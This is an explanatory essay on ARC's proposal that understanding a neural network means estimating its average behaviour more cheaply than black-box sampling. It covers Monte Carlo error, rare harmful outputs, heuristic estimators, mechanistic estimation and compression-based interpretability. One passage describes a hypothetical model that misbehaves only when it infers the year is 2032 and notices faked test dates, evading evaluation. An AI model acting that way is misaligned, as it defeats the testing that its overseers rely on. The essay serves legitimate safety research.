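# Beating black-box sampling as a test of understanding a neural network

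## Sampling a network and what it costs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network does its task well, but it doesn't produce an explanation of how they work together. Engineers can therefore read every weight and still be unable to say how the network arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this, and it has no agreed measure of success. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a measurable standard under which an explanation of a network should let us predict its average behaviour at least as accurately as we could by running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. To judge that proposal, we first need to know how accurate the estimates from random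 inputs are and how much computation they take.

### Networks and averages

The simplest networks in this literature are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of weights to get a new list, passes each new number through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this layer after layer. With two hidden layers, the calculation is M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)), where x is the input, each W is a grid of weights and φ is the non-linear function. A common choice of φ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks including one with four hidden layers, each 256 numbers wide, which has five 256-by-256 grids, or 327,680 weights. The weights fully determine the function, so the same input always gives the same output.

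Language models are much larger, have a different design and usually pick their words partly at random. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, that the randomness makes little difference, because we can treat the random bits as extra input to a fixed function.

"Behaviour" here means the average score of a network's outputs over a chosen distribution of inputs, where a chosen rule gives each output a numerical score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average is the network's accuracy. If the score is the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce, the average is the expected loss. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) is mostly about catastrophes. It uses a second program, a "catastrophe detector", that scores an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, so the average is the probability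 of a catastrophic output.

These numbers are meaningless without a stated input distribution. Wu and colleagues draw inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is easy to write down exactly. To get closer to real use, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut them off before a reply, and had the new model write that reply. Their estimates of misbehaviour rates differed from the rates after release by an average factor of 1.75 with recent traffic, and 2.44 with public chats from 2023 and 2024. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which covers twelve language models, the estimated probability of severe overuse of computing resources also varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution.

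Predicting an average over many inputs is a different problem from predicting a single output. The obvious way to find a single output is to run the network, which takes one pass and gives the exact answer. Averaging over all possible 100-bit inputs this way would take about 10³⁰ passes, which is infeasible. Knowing the average also doesn't determine the individual outputs. For example, two image classifiers can each be right 90% of the time and fail on entirely different pictures.

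### Monte Carlo sampling

The standard way to estimate a network's average score is to run it on N randomly drawn inputs, score the outputs and take the mean. This is Monte Carlo sampling, and it is called black-box sampling when the person doing it never looks inside the network. Enrico Fermi was simulating neutrons with pencil, paper and tables of random numbers in 1935, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024), a course handout. In 1946, Stanislaw Ulam saw that the new electronic computers could do such simulations, and he developed the idea with John von Neumann. Their colleague Nicholas Metropolis took the code name "Monte Carlo" from the casino.

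How far off will the estimate be? MIT OpenCourseWare's *Error Estimates for the Monte Carlo Method* gives the derivation, which is short. Each score is a random draw with some true mean and some variance σ², the average squared distance of a score from that mean. The mean of N scores is right on average, with no tendency to land high or low. Because the draws are independent their variances add, so the sum of the scores has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves

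MSE = σ² / N

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared gap between the estimate and the true value. The typical size of the error is the square root of this, σ/√N. Ten times the precision therefore costs a hundred times as many runs.

A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a network that is right 90% of the time. With 10,000 runs, the typical error in the estimated accuracy is √(0.09/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. Reducing it to 0.03 points takes a million runs. Each run of the MLP with 327,680 weights needs about that many multiplications, so the first estimate takes about 3 billion and the second about 300 billion. Wu and colleagues report squared errors in units of the variance of a single run. Black-box sampling with N runs then scores exactly 1/N, and a rival method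 must score lower with the same amount of computation to beat it.

Sampling is harder to beat than it looks. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs or how irregular the function is. Textbook methods of numerical integration, which evaluate a function at carefully chosen points, are better than sampling for a smooth curve in one dimension, but the Carnegie Mellon University handout notes that the work they need typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with just ten points along each of 256 inputs would have 10²⁵⁶ points. Sampling avoids this growth. ARC finds it an interesting baseline because someone who knows nothing about how the network works can use it.

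### Rare events

Estimating a small probability by sampling takes many samples. Suppose a network gives a harmful output on one input in a million, and an evaluator estimates that rate by running it on 10,000 random inputs. No possible estimate from this experiment is within a factor of ten of the true rate. There is about a 99% chance that all 10,000 outputs are harmless, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise, there is almost always exactly one harmful output, which gives an estimate of one in 10,000, a hundred times too high.

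An event with probability p occurs on average once in 1/p runs, which is a million runs for the one-in-a-million event here. There is still a 37% chance of not seeing the event in a million runs, and three million runs reduce that chance to 5%. Measuring the probability takes many more runs than seeing the event once. After N runs, the typical error as a fraction of p is √((1 − p)/(pN)), so an estimate good to within 10% needs about 100 million runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues do the same calculation for a language model that fails once in 100,000 attempts, and estimating that rate to within one in a million takes about 10 million runs.

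Mean squared error is a misleading measure for rare events. If an event has probability p of one in a million and the network is run N = 10,000 times, the MSE of sampling is about p/N, or 10⁻¹⁰, which looks excellent. But guessing zero without running the network has a squared error of p², or 10⁻¹², which is a hundred times smaller. Wu and colleagues observe that sampling is worse than guessing zero whenever the probability is below 1/N. A method that beats sampling on rare events therefore has not shown much unless it also beats guessing zero.

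Events this rare matter because people use these systems so often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at a million queries a day, a harmful output with probability one in a million occurs about once a day. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares evaluations that might cover thousands of examples with deployments that might handle billions of queries a day.

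Even very large samples can miss rare behaviour. The OpenAI study used about 1.3 million conversations in total. Its test for new kinds of misbehaviour in the newest model used about 700,000 samples and assumed that the audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times. The test could therefore rule out only kinds more common than about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million.

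Angell and colleagues studied the same problem one query at a time. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because an automated judge decided what counted as harmful, and its mistakes add up over so many draws. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful reply for about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Still, the increase is to be expected, since a reply that is rare in any one draw becomes likely to appear at least once over enough draws. A test with one answer per request would have missed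 nearly all of the requests that can produce a harmful reply.

Some methods estimate risk beyond the queries sampled. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each of a modest number of queries is to trigger a bad behaviour, measures how the highest of these probabilities rises as queries are added, and extrapolates the trend to larger numbers of queries. Anthropic reports that in tests on dangerous information, extrapolating for example from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is useful, but it relies on the assumption that the worst untried queries follow the same pattern as the worst ones already tried.

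### Looking inside

All of this is black-box work, in which the evaluator only chooses inputs and reads outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect and experiment on the network's weights and its internal activity, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. The most common experiment is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the internal activity to see what changes.

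The line between black-box and white-box methods is partly a matter of convention. Hilton notes that people usually call ordinary training a black-box method, although it uses gradients, which measure how the output would shift with each small change to the network's parameters, and computing them requires going through the network's internals. Angell and colleagues also combine the two approaches. They need fewer samples because they draw from a modified copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the modification. They make the copy by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which requires white-box access, but the result is still a sampling estimate.

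Reading a network's weights might reveal behaviour that sampling would miss. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well except when it infers from its input that the year is 2032. Testers can change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model may detect that other details do not fit, and then the bad behaviour never appears in any sample. Someone reading the weights might find the branch that checks the year, though this is currently more a hope than a method. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the advantage as not having to wait for even a single catastrophic sample.

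*Competing with sampling* gives an example in which the catastrophe detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions and their independence could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about 3 million runs in total. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the example is artificially tidy, but the saving in it comes from knowing a fact about the system's structure. Access to the weights alone would not be enough, since a person can have a complete list of them without knowing that there are three conditions.

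There are at least four ways to judge whether someone understands a network, beyond having the file it is stored in. ARC proposes the sampling test, which requires an explanation of the network to yield predictions at least as accurate as those from black-box sampling with the same compute. The test rests on a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that this is always possible given suitable advice about the network's structure. ARC means understanding by an algorithm, so the explanation may be as large as the network itself, and humans need not be able to follow it. A second standard is compression, by which a good explanation is short and leaves little about the network to coincidence. A third is successful prediction of interventions, meaning what the network will do after a researcher changes something inside it. The fourth is faithfulness, which requires the explanation to match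 the computation the network actually performs, regardless of how useful it is for prediction.

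## The proposal that understanding means predicting more cheaply than sampling

Physicists have long had a similar test for equations. Richard Feynman reported in his lectures that Paul Dirac claimed to understand an equation if he could work out what its solutions would be like without solving it. In 2005 the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

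For a neural network, the long calculation is running it on many inputs. ARC asks how well we can predict the average result from the network's structure instead. In ARC's version, an algorithm takes the place of the scientist, and it produces a number whose error anyone can measure instead of the qualitative insight.

### Estimates without proof

ARC's work on this began with guesses about mathematics. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the fact that mathematicians often make good estimates of quantities they can't calculate. Its main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is extremely hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. But if we treat the two events as independent, we can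 multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. The presumption of independence generalizes this step. When we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages.

New information can overturn such an estimate. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, which is wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. One of them is that if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime.

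The 2022 paper proposes a "heuristic estimator" to make this style of reasoning precise. It would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and always return a best guess, which further arguments could change. A proof checker, by contrast, returns no verdict unless the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a heuristic estimator should have, but they knew of no algorithm with all six. They see two advantages over Monte Carlo sampling on circuits of logic gates. First, sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², whereas for many circuits an argument about the structure can do so in exponentially less time. Second, they think that analysing the structure reveals something about why the probability has its value, though they could not make this claim precise.

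The equation a³ + b³ = c³ illustrates what ARC expects when a heuristic estimate fails. If we treat the relevant events as independent, we predict infinitely many whole-number solutions, very thinly spread, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which the heuristic argument gives a 5% chance. The equation has no solutions because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either. Once someone points out this dependence between the events, the estimated chance of a solution drops from 100% to zero.

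ARC conjectures that failures of this kind always have a reason. The evidence in the 2022 paper is suggestive at best. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from a list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments informally. The sample is also favourable, because people tend to conjecture things they already have some reason to believe.

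Two works from 2024 developed the theory. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, calls the subject "deductive estimation". *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, illustrates it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the natural guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the guess for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. The other nineteen guesses stay at 4.5, because one digit is no evidence about the others. Calculating all twenty digits gives a sum of 78. The paper also tries to formalise the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, and shows that in one test problem a natural version of this principle requires an intractable calculation.

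By then the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was also focused on neural networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as verifying that a network will not behave dangerously, using mathematical explanations instead of natural-language ones. But ARC still had no particular benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. In 2025, *Competing with sampling*, by Neyman and colleagues at ARC, set the benchmark of doing at least as well as sampling.

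The choice also suits ARC's intended use. Developers could search for the kinds of input most likely to make a model cause a catastrophe, while training the model to be less likely to cause one on those inputs. Both the search and the training require repeatedly estimating the probability of catastrophe, and sampling is far too slow when catastrophes are rare.

### The matching sampling principle

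The principle is easiest to follow in the form that ARC tried first. Let M be a network's architecture, meaning its design with the weights left blank, and let θ be the weights that fill it in. M_θ(x) is then the network's score on an input x, which here is a string of n random bits. The conjecture is that every architecture M has an estimating algorithm G, and that for every choice of weights θ there is some advice π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, with which G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε:

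1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time that it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of a single run, or in symbols (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)], where E is the average over random inputs and Var is the variance.
3. G is mechanistic.

With N = 1/ε², the bound in the second condition is σ²/N, which is the MSE of black-box sampling with N runs. Under the first condition, G may take as long as those N runs, up to a constant factor. The theoretical principle is therefore a little looser than a practical comparison with sampling, since an algorithm that always took ten times as long as sampling would still meet the time limit.

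G is chosen before the weights, so nobody can tailor it to one network, and any information specific to a network has to reach G through θ and π. The advice is chosen before ε, so the same advice has to work for both a quick, rough estimate and a slow, precise one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a practical and a philosophical reason for limiting the advice to roughly the size of the network. Practically, ARC hopes to learn the advice alongside the weights. Philosophically, it thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" if an object had far more structure than its own size.

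*Competing with sampling* points out an obvious flaw in this first version, which is that the advice can contain the answer. Someone could compute the network's average output by brute force, write it down as π, and let G copy it out. G would be very fast and have no error, but it would contain no account of the network's structure.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions instead of one. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a context that it learns only after the advice is fixed. For a language model, c could be a prompt and x the random bits used to choose the words, so that G would have to estimate how often a given prompt gets a harmful reply. The error bound becomes an average over random contexts:

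E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

The repair works only when there are far more contexts than the advice has room for. There are about 10³⁰ answers for 100-bit contexts, too many to list in advice of the permitted length. But there are only 1,024 for 10-bit contexts, and these would easily fit into advice the size of a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

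The proposal requires accuracy only on average across contexts, because requiring it for every context would be too strict. The Alignment Research Center points out that c could be a computer program that the network runs. The advice can't depend on c, so G would have to predict even the worst-case program's behaviour with no advice about that program.

The repaired statement, ARC's main version of the MSP, is only a claim that good advice exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. The "train and explain" version addresses this by adding a training algorithm T and an explaining algorithm E. T turns a string of random bits, s, into weights. E receives the same bits, so it can follow everything that happens in training, and it must produce the advice within a constant multiple of T's running time. The error bound then applies on average over both s and c. If E takes as long as T,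 training and explaining together take twice as long as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. The main version is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power, so T can pick the worst possible weights and E the most helpful advice. Whether anyone can find such advice for real networks is a separate question, and Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks the probability is below 50%.

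G does not have to check that the advice is true. Suppose T tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. E can detect this and include it in the advice, but there may be no short proof for G to check. ARC considered a stricter version in which G can verify its advice, and concluded that G would need more time, by a factor of the length of θ. For the network with 327,680 weights from the previous section, G would be allowed a few hundred thousand times as much computation as sampling, which would make the comparison almost meaningless in practice.

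*Competing with sampling* contains three more variants. The first removes ε by using a larger network that runs the original on m inputs and averages the scores. The variance of that average is 1/m of the original variance, so matching one run of the larger network means matching m runs of the original. ARC says this is almost the same as the main version, provided that one G works for every m.

The second variant applies the principle to ordinary computer programs, with a cut-off at a million steps. Solving this variant would solve the MSP for every architecture, because a program can describe any architecture with a fixed amount of extra length. In the third variant, the random context c is itself the program and there is no advice. As G got more time, its estimates would have to approach the right answer for every program, including those with elaborate hidden structure. G would probably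 have to search for that structure systematically, and ARC calls this claim arguably bold.

### What "mechanistic" means

The third condition is the least precise part of the MSP, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition for it. ARC calls a mechanistic estimate deductive because it follows from the network's structure, and sampling inductive because it generalises from observed cases. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer gives the working rule that you should never assume behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have seen.

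An example from ARC shows how strict this is. Suppose the only advice about a network is a crude argument that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because it counts the 100 outputs it has checked and keeps its guess of 0 for the rest. With 100-bit inputs, the estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

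If the network really does always return 1, sampling is exactly right and the mechanistic estimate is about as wrong as it could be. ARC accepts this seemingly perverse consequence. It believes that when a network always returns 1, there is some short explanation for why, and that G should return 1 only when it has that explanation. The rule against generalising from samples can therefore make estimates much worse, and the MSP depends on good advice to make up for the lost accuracy.

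ARC pursues mechanistic estimates despite the handicap because they have to draw on the reason a network behaves as it does, whereas a sample can show the behavior without the reason. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

The rule also applies inside the network. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't assume they do so in general. The estimator may still use randomness, for example to choose which parts of a network to examine closely, as long as it doesn't treat those parts as representative of the rest.

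Winer makes an exception for data from the outside world. We can't learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help by analysing the network, so an estimator may learn that from samples. Winer argues that training has shaped the network to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nobody has optimised the world in that way. This is reasonable, but it means that what counts as "mechanistic" depends partly on which parts of a system we distrust.

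The circuit (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∧ x₃), where ∧ means "and", shows how advice is meant to work. Each of its three input bits is independently 1 with probability 1/2. The circuit returns 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so treating the brackets as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is too low because both brackets contain x₂. Advice that records this shared input would correct the estimate without running the circuit.

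Shared inputs can make an estimate too high or too low. Christiano and colleagues give a circuit whose last gate returns 1 when its two inputs differ. Those inputs tend to agree because both depend on the same earlier bit. Treating every gate as independent gives an estimated probability of 30/64, or 47%, that the circuit returns 1, but the true probability is 25%.

Winer's main example comes from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(6) is +1 because 6 = 2 × 3, and λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The problem is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion). Sampling would evaluate λ at m random numbers, add up the results and divide by m. Winer instead assumes that each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and gives no information about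 the others. The resulting estimator adds up the same m results but divides by 2³⁰, because the guess for every unchecked number is zero.

With 10,000 evaluations, the typical error of sampling is 0.01. If the values of λ behave like independent coin flips, the typical error of Winer's estimator is about 0.00003, but guessing zero would do almost exactly as well. Nearly all of the improvement over sampling therefore comes from the presumption about λ rather than from the evaluations.

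It therefore matters whether the presumption is sound. The Alignment Research Center post notes that mathematicians can prove that λ is +1 about half the time. It says that the lack of correlation was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when Winer wrote. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026, discovered with the help of the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

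The hypothesis implies that the first N values of λ add up to at most a constant times N^(1/2 + δ), for any δ above zero. Their average therefore shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N, the rate at which the average of N coin flips shrinks. This supports Winer's guess of zero for large N, but it doesn't guarantee a particular error at 2³⁰ because the constant is unspecified.

The values are also not independent. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, which flips the sign of λ. If λ(991332184) = −1, for example, then λ(495666092) must be +1, because 495,666,092 is half of 991,332,184. Yet Winer uses λ(991332184) = −1 as an example of a value that should leave our guesses about all the others unchanged. The doubling rule would be useful advice because it lets about two thirds of the values up to 2³⁰ cancel each other out, so that only the remaining third affects the total. Winer allows for this kind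 of correction, arguing that if the presumption of independence is false, someone could give the estimator a heuristic argument that repairs it.

### Why ARC thinks advice can always make up the difference

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives an informal argument for the MSP using a circuit with 100 input bits. A crude estimate of the circuit's average output is 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs, which give a typical error of 0.005. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a gap this large would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so ARC concludes that something in the circuit's structure must produce it.

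Different gates may share inputs, as in the three-bit circuit, and the advice can include that. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit returns 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no deeper reason. The advice would then be only that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G would use its time to check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. Sampling with 1,024 runs would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points.

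If G has time for only 512 runs, it can check half of the combinations and guess 0.5 for the rest. If we treat the unchecked outputs as coin flips, its MSE is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for sampling, so its typical error is half as large. Because of cases like this, where the improvement is modest, ARC hopes only to match sampling in general, but it expects to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

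The weak point in the argument is the step from "this is not chance" to "there is an explanation short enough to use as advice". The underlying idea, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, is a conjecture. It fits the cubic equation well, along with many other cases in mathematics where people eventually found the reason for a surprising pattern. But a reason that took mathematicians centuries to find may not fit in the advice, or G may not be able to use it within its time limit. The conjecture is also hard to refute by example, because if G does worse than sampling with some piece of advice, ARC's reply is that the advice did not fully explain the structure, and it is hard to show that no better advice exists.

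### Three rare conditions

If the argument is right, understanding a network could make it possible to estimate the probability of rare events with far fewer runs. In the previous section's example, a catastrophe requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling alone would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each separately, using about 3 million runs in total.

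This estimate would be very rough, however. Each condition gets a million runs, so the chance of seeing all three is only about 25%, and three times out of four the estimated probability of catastrophe is zero. The typical error is about 2.6 times the true probability, which makes the MSE seven times that of simply guessing zero, though still tens of billions of times smaller than that of sampling the catastrophe directly with the same number of runs. It takes about 12 million runs in total to beat guessing zero, and about 900 million to get within 10% of the true value. Knowing the structure still greatly reduces the number of runs needed, since direct sampling would take about 10²⁰ to reach that precision.

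The estimate is accurate only if the conditions are independent. If the three always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Even if only one input in a billion triggered all three through some common cause, the probability of catastrophe would be about a billion times higher than the estimate. The rate of each condition would rise by only a tenth of a percent, too little to notice in a few million runs.

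Sampling can't realistically show that two conditions of this kind are independent. If they are, they occur together once in a trillion runs, so comparing their joint rate with the predicted one would take trillions of runs. We have to establish independence by analysing the model, the detector and the input distribution. That analysis would be the hard part in real networks, and the example assumes that someone has already done it.

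The estimate is also not fully mechanistic by Winer's rule, because it uses samples to find how often each condition occurs. The Alignment Research Center suggests that understanding the structure of the three conditions could let the estimate use even less compute.

### A limited kind of understanding

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledge that this is far from what most people mean by understanding. They expect neural networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for a person to grasp in full, so they require only that the estimating algorithm be able to use the explanation. ARC says it aims for full understanding by an algorithm, while almost all other interpretability research aims for partial understanding by humans.

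ARC differs most here from Dirac and from de Regt and Dieks, who were describing a scientist's skill. A physicist who can foresee the solutions of an equation can usually explain the reasoning to a colleague and adapt it to a new problem. An algorithm that turns a billion numbers of advice into an accurate average may provide neither an explanation nor reasoning that can be adapted. Christiano has said that this notion of understanding is much more limited than the one interpretability researchers usually have in mind. He hopes it is a productive substitute because it gives people concrete questions on which they can make faster progress, and he thinks it would still be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

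The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a higher goal than matching sampling. *AlgZoo*, its post about a collection of tiny trained networks, treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss. Such an estimate can be very poor. For example, if a network has to choose between 10 numbers, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no knowledge of the weights. ARC therefore grades these estimates in two ways. For practical purposes, it compares their mean squared error with that of sampling at the same compute. To decide whether it fully understands a network, it uses surprise accounting, which counts how much about the network's performance remains a coincidence. ARC generally considers matching sampling the easier standard to meet, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

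## Understanding as compression

Surprise accounting belongs to a family of ideas that treat understanding something as having a short description from which the rest follows. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) gives a philosophical version, which starts with an example from logic teaching. Just before an exam, a student may be able to recite a 20- or 30-step proof that the teacher has never memorised. But the student may be stuck after forgetting one step, while the teacher can rebuild the proof from a few basic facts and rules.

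On this account, one person understands a thing better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses is information about the textbook, but it wouldn't help someone pass a logic exam.

One objection is that some compression has nothing to do with understanding. For example, a computer can shrink a file containing a proof by finding repeated symbols. Wilkenfeld replies that the account is about people, who could hardly store a proof that way, and that the kinds of compression people can use generally help them understand. ARC can't give this reply, because its explanations are meant for algorithms.

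Noisy data raise another difficulty. Suppose 22 measurements follow a simple curve with some random error. A more complicated curve might fit them so closely that it takes less space to write down than the simple curve plus a list of 22 errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve then gives a better understanding of those 22 points. The simple curve is better for predicting new points, and so for understanding how the data fit into the wider world. ARC's requirement that an estimator answer questions about many contexts similarly rewards descriptions that work beyond the cases already in hand.

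### Separating structure from noise

The standard measure of how far we can compress a string of bits x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity, because a short program can print it. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

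Most strings are barely compressible, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. A million coin flips will therefore almost certainly have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, near the maximum for their length. Their complexity is this high, even though the only important thing about them is that they are random, because Kolmogorov complexity counts noise as well as structure.

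Sophistication is an attempt to count only the structure. We describe the string in two steps, first specifying a set that contains it and then saying which member of the set it is. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program for a set S in which x looks like a random member:

min K(S), subject to K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c

Here |S| is the number of strings in S, K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S, and c is a small allowance. Picking out a member of S by its position takes log₂|S| bits, so the condition means that no program can pick out x in many fewer bits. For the coin flips, S can be the set of all million-bit strings, which a very short program can specify. For the alternating string, S can contain just that string, and the program is again very short. Both strings therefore have almost no sophistication, although their complexities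 are at opposite extremes.

No program can compute the complexity or sophistication of every string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out a further obstacle, which follows from a 1974 theorem by Gregory Chaitin. Any given formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and nobody can prove within that system that a particular string's complexity exceeds it. The same limit applies to sophistication, up to a constant. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but we can't prove that a particular string, such as the weights of a large network, is one of them. In practice, researchers therefore use the shortest description they can find within a restricted class.

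### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle scores an explanation H of some data x by adding two lengths:

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation. The other term is the number needed to write down the data with the explanation's help, and it is small when the explanation makes the data probable. An explanation that lists all the data leaves no errors but is as long as the data, while an empty explanation takes no bits but leaves all the data to be written out.

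*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the principle to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, stands for something recognisable. They usually train the autoencoder to use as few features at a time as possible, but in the extreme this produces a dictionary with a separate entry for every pattern of activity, which explains nothing.

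Ayonrinde and colleagues count bits instead. If k features are active out of a dictionary of D, the description takes up to about k(B + log₂ D) bits, where B is the number of bits for each feature's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to identify the feature. One autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model, has 25,000 features, with 65 active at a time. With B = 7, it needs 1,405 bits for each token (a word or part of a word). Writing out the model's 768 internal numbers at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

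The paper gives 13,993 bits for the extreme dictionary, but the correct figure is about 2,006, because the two terms in the bracket should be added, not multiplied. The autoencoder still does best, but by a much smaller margin, and it has the advantage of being approximate, capturing only 93% of the variance in the activity. None of these figures includes the dictionary itself. The autoencoder's dictionary has 19.2 million numbers. At 7 bits each, the bits saved compared with writing out the activity directly would make up for the dictionary's size after about 34,000 tokens. The extreme dictionary would never save enough bits to make up for its size, because it is as large as the data.

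The researchers also trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The features of the autoencoder with the shortest description looked like pen strokes that many digits share. Autoencoders that used fewer features at a time learned something close to whole digits, and those that used more learned small fragments. This is encouraging, but it depends on the researchers' own interpretation of the features and comes from one small dataset.

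Counting bits can also show whether a dictionary needs an extra entry. If two features are each active 10% of the time, independently, describing them separately takes 0.94 bits on average. Adding a third entry for when both occur reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, which improves the score on the usual training goal, but it lengthens the description to 0.95 bits. If the two features always occurred together, a single combined entry would be worth having because it would take only 0.47 bits.

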